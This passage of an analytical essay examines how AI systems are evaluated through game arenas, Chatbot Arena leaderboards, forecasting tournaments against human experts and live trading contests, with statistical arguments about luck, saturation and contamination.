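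Simple games offer less protection against contamination. Mammadli and colleagues used five games, including the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Auction textbooks explain that the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. A model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) always did this and had the highest average score of ten models, the largest of which was more than 20 times its size. We can't tell from the score whether the model worked out the strategy or remembered it.

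### Can an arena run out?

Murphy argues that *Agent Island* is unlikely to saturate because a new model can always beat the current leader. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise expect play in Game Arena to get stronger as models improve. A contest has no maximum score, unlike a test with 100 questions, but it can still saturate if the best players become equally good.

Mammadli and colleagues point out that game theory predicts this for two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of such a game gives a player the same average result, called the value of the game, and an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least that value against any opponent. If two players are each within a small distance ε of this guarantee, the first player's average result is at least the value minus ε, and at most the value plus ε because the second player has a similar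 guarantee. As both improve, ε shrinks and their results become indistinguishable.

For example, suppose the value is an even split and ε is 0.01. The better player's expected score is then at most 0.51, a lead of about 7 Elo points. If there are no draws, a lead of that size takes about 10,000 games to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck.

The evidence that language models have reached this point is weak. Mammadli and colleagues had ten models play Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide their troops among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The models' average scores all fell between 48.5 and 50.6 out of 100. Near-equilibrium play would produce scores this close, but so would ten models that all divided their troops evenly, which is an easy strategy to beat. The models in Game Arena's poker league were far from equal. The best won 46.6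 big blinds per 100 hands and the worst lost 94.9.

Mammadli and colleagues recommend games that are not zero-sum, because these can have many equilibria with very different results. The models they tested scored from 7.8 to 48.9 in a game where two firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. But such scores partly measure temperament. In the game of Chicken, each player chooses whether to swerve or dare, and the worst outcome comes when both dare. One model dared 96% of the time and scored 69.6, while two related models that never dared scored above 87. Daring would have been the better choice against opponents that always swerve.

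The theorem covers only two players, so it does not apply directly to *Agent Island*. With seven players, players can form alliances, and different equilibria can favour different players.

Forecasting tournaments can saturate in a similar way, because nobody can do better than forecasting the true probability. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% has an expected Brier score only 0.0001 better than one who says 69%. It would take roughly 34,000 independent questions like this one for the difference to reach two standard errors. Two excellent forecasters could therefore compete for years without a clear winner.

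### Tuning to the arena

Developers can also improve their score by adapting to the arena itself. The best-documented case concerns Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between two models' answers. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some companies could test many unnamed versions of a model there and publish only the best one's score. They traced 27 such versions to Meta in the run-up to its release of Llama 4. (Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which also enters models in Chatbot Arena.)

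Picking the highest of several scores favours luck as well as quality. If 27 identical models each receive a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 20 points above their true rating. Singh and colleagues demonstrated the problem by entering the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them.

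The site's operators dispute how much this matters. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the margins of error of those two scores overlap. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that picks the best of several scores is exploiting chance differences. LMArena's better reply concerns the size of the effect, which it estimates at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger gains, but the figures are reported inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objects that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions differ, which the researchers chose arbitrarily.

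The site, now called Arena, has since changed its rules. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) still allows companies to test several private versions, but a privately tested model's score now counts as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after its public release. This is a sensible remedy for lucky scores, since the new votes are independent of those the company used to choose the model.

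Collecting new votes doesn't correct for training on the arena's own data. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 requests taken from the site, and used another language model as the judge.

| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU |
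|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a fixed test of knowledge, did not improve. LMArena fairly objects that ArenaHard is itself a fixed test without human votes, so the experiment did not measure a gain on the live site. MMLU is also a narrow comparison, because practice at answering visitors' requests could make a model more useful without teaching it new facts. But the experiment shows that practising on one arena's requests can raise a model's score on similar requests much more than its other scores.

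Such practice is useful because visitors to Chatbot Arena repeat some requests. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. The test is still fresher than a fixed list of questions.

A forecasting contest can reward a lucky entry too. Paleka and colleagues imagine a system that in September 2024 has to predict political and economic events in 2025. Many of the answers depend on who wins the US presidential election. A well-calibrated forecaster allows for both results, while one that treats a single winner as certain will do very well if right and very badly if wrong. Among many systems with different biases, the top one is therefore likely to be overconfident and lucky. They recommend testing over several separate periods, with different starting dates, so that the ranking doesn't depend on one election.

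### A live contest happens only once

Yu and colleagues had 21 models trade live for 50 days. Wang points out that nobody can rerun this test, so a model released next year can never trade on those days. If the new model earns more in a later contest, it may be better, or the market may have been easier.

Running an old model next to the new one would help, but only while the old one is available. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena had almost entirely stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models to voters. In their simulation with four models, retiring one while visitors' requests were changing could alter the final ranking.

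A one-off contest also makes luck harder to measure. In Wang's backtests, two runs of the same model on the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. Organisers of a live contest can reduce this kind of luck by entering several copies of each model and averaging their results. But all the copies trade in the same market, so a model whose style happens to suit those 50 days will still look better than it is.

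Organisers could record every price and headline from a live contest and replay them for later models. But the results are public by then, and a later model may have learned them in training. The replay is a backtest, with the same risk of contamination as any other.

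## How well do AI systems forecast against people?

In the second quarter of 2025, a team of Metaculus's best human forecasters easily beat a team of the best AI systems. A year later the two teams' scores were almost equal. ForecastBench, a separate project, has also found that the gap is narrowing, and AI systems now finish near the top of contests that anyone can enter. These results suggest that AI systems are about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions, but do not yet show that they are better. Some of the comparisons are also much fairer than others.

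### How FutureEval works

Metaculus's *FutureEval* project measures the forecasting ability of AI systems, which it calls bots. Metaculus runs major models with a fixed set of instructions and ranks them, holds tournaments for forecasting systems that outside developers build, and has Pro forecasters answer some of the same questions.

In the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January 7 to April 15, 173 bots competed on 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of them. One question was whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before March 15. Metaculus drew the Pros' questions at random from each week's list, subject to some scheduling constraints.

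The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had only the last hour and a half of those three days and, as in early 2025, could not see the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus scored both sides on their forecasts when the question closed.

For the bot team, Metaculus chose the ten bots with the highest total peer scores on questions that the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their scores on the questions that both teams answered would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions. Each team's forecast on a yes-or-no question was the median of its members' forecasts. For quantities, Metaculus averaged the members' probability distributions.

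### Six seasons of scores

The table gives the bot team's average head-to-head score against the Pros. A negative score means the Pros were more accurate. The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026). The summer interval is calculated from the p-value Wilson reports.

| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
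| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The first four scores have no clear trend. Their intervals overlap so much that, as Metaculus noted in 2025, the bots' true score might have been about −15 throughout that period. The jump from there to spring 2026 is too large to attribute to chance. There is no score for the second half of 2025, so it is unclear whether the gap closed gradually or all at once.

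The change in the mix of question types explains little of the jump. In Q2 2025 the bots did worst on multiple-choice questions, scoring −32.9, and the spring tournament had fewer of these. But weighting the Q2 results for each type by the spring mix raises the overall Q2 score only from −20.0 to −18.7. The bots improved on every type of question. Their score on questions about quantities rose from −23.2 to +3.47, although the spring figure is based on fewer than 30 questions.

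The two teams also disagreed less. Judging by the widths of the intervals, the standard deviation of the score on a single question fell from about 42 points to about 18. This may be partly because the Pros use AI too. Metaculus suggested in 2025 that better AI tools might be speeding up their research, though the Pros it asked gave more credit to learning to work as a team. In an experiment with 991 people that Metaculus cites, an assistant based on the much older GPT-4 Turbo made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate. FutureEval therefore compares AI systems with skilled people who use AI tools, and unaided people would probably have done worse.

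### What a statistical tie means

Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for the summer result. If the two teams were equally good, a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction would appear in about 93.5% of such tournaments. This doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance that the teams are equal. A small or noisy tournament can produce a high p-value even when one side is better.

Where the Pros gave the true outcome a 70% probability, the spring interval is consistent with the bots typically giving it about 67% to 72%, and the summer interval with about 66% to 74%. These intervals rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025, but either side could still be slightly better.

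If the Pros' true lead were 1.25 points, the tournament would need about 840 shared questions like those in spring for that lead to reach two standard errors. With about 100 shared questions per tournament and three tournaments a year, collecting them would take nearly three years, and the bots will have changed long before then.

The average also doesn't show how often each team won or by how much. In spring the Pros outscored the bots on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The Pros' higher win rate doesn't by itself show that they were better, because a team that is slightly more confident than its rival can win most questions narrowly and lose the others heavily without being more accurate. Suppose one team gives an event a 90% chance and the other gives it 85%. The more confident team gains 6 points on its rival if the event happens and loses 41 if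 it doesn't. If the true chance is 88%, the two teams are about equally accurate, yet the more confident team wins 88% of the time.

### Individuals and teams

Metaculus also ranks individual Pros and bots together on the questions they share. In Q2 2025, all ten Pros finished ahead of every bot. In spring 2026, Pros took the first nine places, and the last Pro finished twelfth, behind two bots. In summer 2026, Pros took the first four places and six of the top ten.

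These rankings favor people more than the team scores do. One likely reason is that the Pros could see one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast drew on what the others knew. The bots worked separately, so combining their forecasts could add more. In spring the top bot scored −4.51 on its own against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2.

The rankings also use total points, so a bot falls behind when it leaves questions unanswered. In spring, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut would have come fifth on average score, but it came fifteenth because it answered only 71 of the 99 questions. Its average is also less certain because it answered fewer questions. Unanswered questions matter to anyone who wants a reliable service, but they are poor evidence about a bot's judgement. On the other hand, the best of 173 bots has probably had more luck than the best of ten Pros,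 which makes it more impressive that Pros held the top places.

### Why 274 bots did worse than ten

A team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. This is surprising if one expects larger crowds to forecast better. In spring, too, performance began to fall when teams grew beyond about ten members, then levelled off at around 50.

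A simple model shows why. Suppose that part of each bot's error is common to all the bots, because they read the same news or use the same models, and the rest is its own. When n equally good bots average their forecasts, the expected squared error is:

error of the average = shared error + (individual error / n)

Averaging ten bots removes 90% of the individual part. Going from ten to 274 can remove only about another 10%, and none of the shared part. The extra bots are also weaker than the first ten, because Metaculus adds bots in order of their record, and the small gain from averaging can't make up for the drop in quality.

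### How a forecasting bot works

Metaculus runs its own bots to compare models, and most of them are very simple. Each of these simple bots searches for news about the question and passes the results to a language model with about 30 lines of instructions. The model has to write down how much time is left, what will happen if nothing changes, and a scenario for each answer. The instructions also say that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. The model makes five forecasts, and the bot submits a combination of them.

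Leading systems put much more work into research. The bot that won in Q2 2025, built by a developer called Panshul42, wrote one report on how often similar events had happened and another on the specifics of the current case. It gathered material in six or seven steps, then collected five forecasts from three models. Cassi, the top system on ForecastBench in July 2026, breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries for them and filters the results by relevance and date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

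A bot's thorough research can turn up facts that a person would rarely have time to find. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) describes a bot from the startup Preseen that read Amharic election results in documents from Ethiopia's election board and followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travel. De Neufville, a forecaster who has been working with Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks he gave too much weight to hard-to-quantify judgement.

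Some developers adjust the probabilities after the models have produced them. The usual method, Platt scaling, works on the log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The developer fits a and b to past questions. If a bot has been overconfident, b is below 1 and moves its forecasts towards 50%. With a at 0 and b at 0.8, for example, a forecast of 95% becomes 91%. Metaculus found that this method improved bots' Brier scores on yes-or-no questions by 0.016 on average. Many developers also set a maximum and minimum probability, so that a misread question can't erase a season's gains. Ordinary bugs also lower scores, and one bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a mistake over units.

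The evidence is less clear on which of these features matter most. In a survey of 39 developers after the fall 2025 tournament, prize winners averaged about 28 language model calls per question and 1.75 research sources, compared with 7 and 1.00 for the others. But developers who make more calls may also differ in other ways. Metaculus tested 33 features in the spring 2026 survey, and none had a statistically significant link with performance after correcting for the number of tests. Spending a long time on a bot isn't essential either, since hobbyists made seven of the top ten that spring.

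### What a scaffold adds

A scaffold is the program built around a model to supply searches, tools, prompts and repeated attempts. Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the models. In the fall 2025 tournament, the five best scaffolded bots beat a simple bot by between 5 and 11 peer points per question. Without scaffolds, the best available models were improving by about 0.9 points a month. At that rate, the bots' lead equals 6 to 12 months of progress, with nine in the middle.

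The estimate is rough and probably overstates the value of scaffolds, because the five best bots in a large field were probably lucky as well as good. The benefit also seems to be recent. Metaculus's best simple bot came first in Q1 2025 and second of 96 in Q2, so elaborate scaffolds added little or nothing then. It fell to 14th of 134 in fall 2025 and 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

Metaculus interprets this drop as a sign that models have become better at using scaffolds. That is plausible, but the spring ranking exaggerates the effect. Outside developers could switch to newer models during the season, while Metaculus left its own bots unchanged. The best simple bot ran GPT-5.1, while nine of the top ten outside developers who answered the survey used GPT-5.4. The comparison from the fall season is better evidence because the scaffolded bots and the simple bot both ran GPT-5.

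The model still matters a great deal. In spring, Metaculus ran eight pairs of simple bots. The bots in each pair differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the bot that reasoned more won in every pair. With GPT-5.1, the extra reasoning raised the average score from 4.6 to 11.3.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench belongs to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Philip Tetlock. It compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of yes-or-no question, called dataset questions and market questions. A program generates the dataset questions from data series such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflict. The market questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and often concern one-off events. Each round has 250 questions of each kind.

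In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system was the highest-ranked AI and the first to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. AI systems had already matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May. In October 2025 the institute had projected parity from its trend line for November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028, so the result came a few months early.

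Harford reported in October that the superforecasters scored 68.9 on the overall index and the best AI systems 68.8, both far below the 100 that perfect foresight would score. Ordinary people scored 62.8, and language models without special preparation scored just over 61. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to everything that happened and 31.1% to everything that didn't.

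The institute describes several systems as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, but the evidence for this varies. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, about 0.15 for two systems from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. If DeepMind's system were as accurate as the superforecasters, it would trail them by at least this much about one time in seven, so the result doesn't establish whether the superforecasters are better.

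The bigger problem is that the human forecasts are old. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that the human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The AI systems have since answered different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price. The institute concedes that its comparison still becomes less reliable over time. Collecting more AI forecasts can't fix this, because it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the human score.

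The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. Harford wrote in mid-October that the institute was still gathering human forecasts, and the blogger Scott Alexander still relied on the July result in a November essay.

### Objections to the parity claim

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, answered the institute in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the superforecasters in 2024 worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. It cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. Taking the median of 39 people's forecasts recovers some of the benefit of a team, but people who never talk can't correct one another's mistakes or share what they have found.

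The company also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. ForecastBench gives forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and forecasts from GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Dominus tested this by calculating the score a forecaster would get by submitting the market price unchanged. In August 2026, that score was 70.9 on the index for market questions.

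| Forecaster, market questions only | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own simple models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the day the forecast was due | 72.3 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, so most of the AI systems would have scored better by copying it. But copying can't account for Cassi's result, which is well above the score that even the later price would have received. The superforecasters also saw the price, and some mentioned it in their explanations.

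Even the lead over the market is uncertain. With 527 entries, a few would appear to beat the market price by chance, and none clearly beat it once Dominus corrected for that. Cassi and the superforecasters each passed an uncorrected test. Dominus argues that skipping the correction is reasonable for these two because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Their margins over the market overlap so heavily that Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters is little evidence that it forecasts better.

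Good Judgment's complaints about old forecasts and solitary forecasters do not apply to FutureEval, where the Pros make current forecasts, discuss them and answer the same questions as the bots. In July, Good Judgment could point out that Metaculus's Pros had won every season "by a large margin". *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) undermined this point in September by reporting the spring figures. FutureEval is therefore the stronger evidence for near-equality, although it has far fewer questions.

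### Open contests

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions, open to both people and bots. In summer 2025 the best bot, from the British startup Mantic, came eighth. In spring 2026 people took the first two places and a bot from Preseen came third. On August 20, near the end of the summer 2026 cup, a bot called laertes was first with 661 points, ahead of a person, benshindel, with 621. According to de Neufville, bots held five of the top ten places.

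A scaffolded bot can compete for first place in the Cup, but Metaculus's simple bots still rank below the middle of the regular competitors. In summer 2025, its simple bot came 37th of the 51 competitors who forecast on more than three-quarters of the questions. It was also 37th of all 551 entrants, but that total includes people who answered only a few questions. In spring 2026, a newer simple bot came 33rd of 54 among those who met the same three-quarters threshold.

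One season of the Cup is weak evidence of any single competitor's skill. Only two of the people in the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer contest, and Preseen's bot Preseen-Chestnut had dropped to 40th. De Neufville himself compares the Cup to an exhibition match. But luck should help people and bots about equally, so several independent bots rising towards the top is better evidence than one bot's rank.

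Metaculus also runs Market Pulse, a tournament on financial questions. In 2026, Preseen's bot finished ahead of every human competitor, including one of the strongest forecasters in the Cup.

### Scott Alexander's reading

Alexander tried to combine these results in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2026). He extended Metaculus's trend for unscaffolded models to July and added nine months of progress to account for a scaffold. That put the best AI systems at about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for the Pros, and implied parity in about six months. He said people in the field thought nine months was too low. After also considering the Cup and some reports of bots' trading profits, he judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart. If forced to guess, he would have put bots very slightly ahead in finance and people very slightly ahead in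 everything else.

The spring and summer FutureEval scores, which came out later, support that view. In them, teams are nearly equal and individual Pros still hold the top places. But his title overstates his conclusion, and there is little evidence for the guess about finance. Market Pulse is only one tournament, and most people who report large profits are selling a bot. The bots' good spring result on questions about quantities also supports the guess about finance, but Metaculus warns that the samples are too small to rely on.

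By November, Alexander (2026) was writing in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. The results are consistent with "equal", but the evidence for "beat" is limited to Cup standings and ForecastBench rankings whose margins are well within chance. He also estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialised systems and would match top people by the end of the year.

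These results come from traditional questions, which ask whether something will happen by a certain date. The FutureEval questions resolve within months, so they don't test forecasts about the next decade. Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on traditional ones. Experts Alexander consulted thought AI systems had improved since then but were still behind the best superforecasters. The institute is developing a test that uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see what follows.

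AI progress is another subject that both people and AI systems have forecast poorly. Alexander notes that in summer 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of open problems in mathematics, before the end of the year. He counts this among a series of forecasts that underestimated how fast AI would advance.

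## Does trading profit measure an AI system's skill?

Many AI systems have lost money in public trading contests, and few have clearly done better than buying and holding the same assets. These results are weaker evidence about skill than they seem, because the contests last for weeks and it can take years to tell a skilled trader from a lucky one. Most reports of AI systems making fortunes come from the people who built the systems.

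### Why profit is a hard test

A market price reflects what other traders know. If p is the true chance of an event and q is the price of a contract that pays $1 if it happens, a buyer's expected profit before fees is p − q. To make money on average, a trader has to find prices that are wrong and know whether they are too high or too low.

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this argument to justify a contest in which AI models trade on prediction markets. Buying a contract at 20 cents and being right suggests that the model's forecast was better than the crowd's, while buying at 99 cents shows almost nothing because traders already expect the event. Zhang and colleagues consider trading a stricter test than ordinary forecasting, in which a system can score well by agreeing with the crowd.

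A single winning bet on an event the market gave a 20% chance is weak evidence of skill, because the bet would win one time in five even if the market was right. If the true chance was 40%, the win was only twice as likely, so it takes many bets to show skill. A lack of profit is also hard to interpret. A system that forecasts exactly as well as the market will break even on average before costs, but so will one that picks bets by flipping a coin.

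### What the contests found

For about 17 days in October and November 2025, the company Nof1 ran Alpha Arena, a contest in which six models each received $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies. According to the blog post *Zero alpha* (2025), a program sent each model the latest market data and the state of its account every three minutes, and the model decided whether to buy, sell or hold. The models received no news, only long series of numbers, which Nof1's Jay Azhang acknowledged language models don't handle very well.

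Four of the six models lost money, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. Qwen3 Max gained $2,232 and DeepSeek gained $489, while Claude Sonnet lost $3,081, Grok $4,531, Gemini $5,671 and ChatGPT $6,267. Together, the six models lost 28% of their money. Yet on October 27, a week before the contest ended, Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money.

Zhang and colleagues ran a longer contest, from January 12 to March 9, 2026, in which six models each traded $10,000 of real money on Kalshi, a US prediction market. All six lost money, with returns from −16.0% for GLM-4.7 to −30.8% for Grok 4.1 Fast. The available markets ranged from politics to the Oscars, but between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets were on the weather.

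This ranking also depended on the end date. An early version of Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on February 6, after 17 days of correct weather and financial predictions. On February 11, it lost 9% in about five hours when several related bets went wrong at once, and it finished down 20.0%.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences between models to forecasting accuracy and discipline, not luck. Grok 4.20 won 51.9% of its settled bets, compared with 15.4% for the last-placed model. But the share of bets won doesn't reflect the prices paid, and GLM-4.7 finished first despite winning only 30.9% of its settled bets. A trader can make money by winning 30% of bets bought at 20 cents, or lose money while winning 70% of bets bought at 80 cents.

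The same models also traded for 28 days from February 9 on Polymarket, a prediction market where they could search for their own opportunities, and lost only 1.1% on average. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi over the same weeks, but that figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. The average Kalshi account was down 13.8% by February 14 and 24.0% by March 9, which is a loss of about 12% over those last 23 days. The models may have lost less on Polymarket mostly because they bet less there. Together they made about 17 trades a day on Polymarket and 51 a day on Kalshi, and one of them never traded on Polymarket at all.

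LiveTradeBench, a 50-day contest run by Yu and colleagues from August to October 2025, used imaginary money at live prices. All 21 models made money trading 15 large US shares, with returns from 1.8% to 6.3%. They could hold shares or cash but could not bet on prices falling, so a rising market would have raised all their returns. On Polymarket, only four models made money, and returns ranged from −57.6% to +20.5%. A model's risk-adjusted return in one market was almost uncorrelated with its result in the other.

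Yu and colleagues checked whether the models were guessing at random by recalculating their returns as if each decision had taken effect several days late. On Polymarket, the delay lowered returns by about 2 percentage points, which suggests that the decisions responded to current information. But the models still lost an average of 22% there, so responding to information was not enough to make money. A two-day delay made almost no difference to returns on shares.

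*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) is the most optimistic contest report, concluding that AI agents "can indeed trade profitably in real time". Its Agent Market Arena combined four trading programs with five language models, and each combination traded two stocks and two cryptocurrencies in August and September 2025. The results table is less favourable than the conclusion. Buying and holding Tesla shares returned 46.88%, more than any of the 20 combinations made on Tesla. Two combinations beat buying and holding on Bitcoin, and five did on Ether. Sixteen beat it on the drug company BioMarin, but BioMarin's shares fell, so a trader could have beaten it by holding no shares.

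One of the four programs, HedgeFundAgent, had identical returns with all five language models, to a hundredth of a percent. Qian and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. It also means that those results can't be used to tell which model is the better trader.

Rankings differ between contests too. In six weeks of live currency trading, Qwen, Kimi and Seed gained the most, while DeepSeek, MiniMax and Claude lost substantially (Jiang, Li and colleagues, *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*). DeepSeek had made money in Alpha Arena. Qwen had won that contest, but a different Qwen model had the worst Polymarket result in LiveTradeBench.

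### How long it takes to rule out luck

A short calculation shows why these rankings are so unstable. Averaging returns over more years reduces the effect of luck, but only with the square root of time. For a Sharpe ratio calculated from yearly returns, the t-statistic, which measures how many standard errors the average return above cash is from zero, is therefore:

t = Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

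A strategy with an annualized Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about four years to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, t = 2. A strategy with a ratio of 2 takes one year, and after the 17 days of Alpha Arena its expected t is only 2 × √(17/365), or about 0.43.

| Contest | Length | Sharpe ratio needed for t = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Arena | 17 days | 9.3 |
| Prediction Arena, on Kalshi | 57 days | 5.1 |
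| Agent Market Arena | 61 days | 4.9 |
| LiveTradeBench, shares | 50 trading days | 4.5 |

The best Sharpe ratio for shares in LiveTradeBench was 2.64, which gives a t-statistic of about 1.2. In Agent Market Arena, one combination had a ratio of 6.47 on Tesla and a t of about 2.6. But buying and holding Tesla had a ratio of 6.00 and a t of about 2.5, so both ratios were high mainly because Tesla's shares rose steeply. To demonstrate skill, a trader needs a high t for alpha, the part of the return that market exposure doesn't explain.

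*Zero alpha* approaches the same problem by simulating a trader that bought and sold Alpha Arena's cryptocurrencies at random, with similar borrowing and a similar number of trades. In about 10% of runs, the random trader did as well as the best model had done by around October 27, when it had more than doubled its money. With six independent random traders, the chance that at least one would do this well is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. The paper found no sign in the final results that any model had done better than random.

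Losses are hard to interpret for the same reason. A trader without skill breaks even on average before costs and loses money after them, so fees and chance could easily explain why four of the six models lost. The blogger's own bet illustrates how little we can learn from one result. Traders on Polymarket were betting on which model would finish last, and near the end a share in Grok cost 1 cent. The blogger's forecasting model gave Grok a 9% chance of finishing last, so the blogger bet a dollar, and lost. If the 9% was right, the bet was excellent even though it had a 91% chance of losing.

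### A longer test

Backtests can cover more time than live contests. Wang used rta-bench-1, the backtest with carefully timed news, to collect 91 runs of six models over three periods. Shares rose in 2026, fell for most of 2022, and crashed and recovered in 2020. Each run starts with $100,000 of imaginary money. After every fifth trading day, the model receives its portfolio, along with prices, indicators and recent headlines for 56 large US companies. It can hold shares in up to ten of them, but cannot borrow or bet on prices falling. It trades at the next morning's price and pays trading costs.

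The table shows average percentage returns for runs that hid company names and dates. The fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8 | −3.7 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3 | −8.4 | +13.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2 | −5.3 | +16.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1 | +0.4 | +25.4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4 | +1.4 | +7.4 |
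| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6 | −1.6 | +10.6 |
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1 | −18.6 | +17.2 |
| Equal amounts of all 56 shares | +11.4 | −12.4 | +40.1 |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0 | −5.9 | +67.4 |

In a contest held only in 2022, all six models would have beaten the index, and two would have made money while it fell 18.6%, because they kept more than half their money in cash on an average day. The same caution reduced their returns in 2026 and was badly timed in 2020. The models had 69% of their money in shares when the market peaked in February 2020, 14% at the bottom in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

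Wang split each run's return into alpha and the parts that came from exposure to the market as a whole, small companies, growth companies and recent winners. In the median run, exposure accounted for 78% of the combined size of alpha and these parts. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic, positive or negative, was 1.79.

That alone would be weak evidence against skill, because the typical run's alpha had a standard error of 7.2% a year. A model that truly earned an extra 5% a year would have reached significance only about one time in ten. The average alpha across all the runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%, so these models are unlikely to share much trading skill.

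Individual trades provide more evidence than yearly returns because there are many more of them. Over the five trading days after each of the 9,101 buys and sells, the models' choices earned 0.10% less than the index on average (95% interval −0.30% to +0.09%). Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same sector on the same day. Runs with no skill would average the 50th percentile of these random versions, and the models' runs averaged the 54th. Seven runs were above the 95th percentile, but six were below the 5th.

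All five models that traded more than a few times consistently preferred shares with good news, but for these large companies the news score was almost uncorrelated with the following week's return relative to the index (rank correlation 0.004). When Wang removed the headlines, two models earned about as much as before (a difference of −0.3 points, 95% interval −3.4 to +2.7).

The returns of two runs of the same model differed by 5.2 percentage points on average, more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026. If the differences between runs follow a normal distribution, a single run has a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Someone comparing two models whose true returns differ by 2 points would then need about 42 runs of each model for the difference to reach two standard errors.

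Wang emphasises that a trend-following rule, which buys when a share's recent average price rises above its longer-term average, made more than every AI run in 2026 and 2020. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Wang tested five textbook rules, and the other four all trailed the S&P 500 fund in 2026. The listed shares also belong to companies that are among the largest today, so any rule that held them in 2020 looks good. The comparison with random shares avoids both problems and is better evidence that the models had no skill at picking shares.

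### What about stronger systems?

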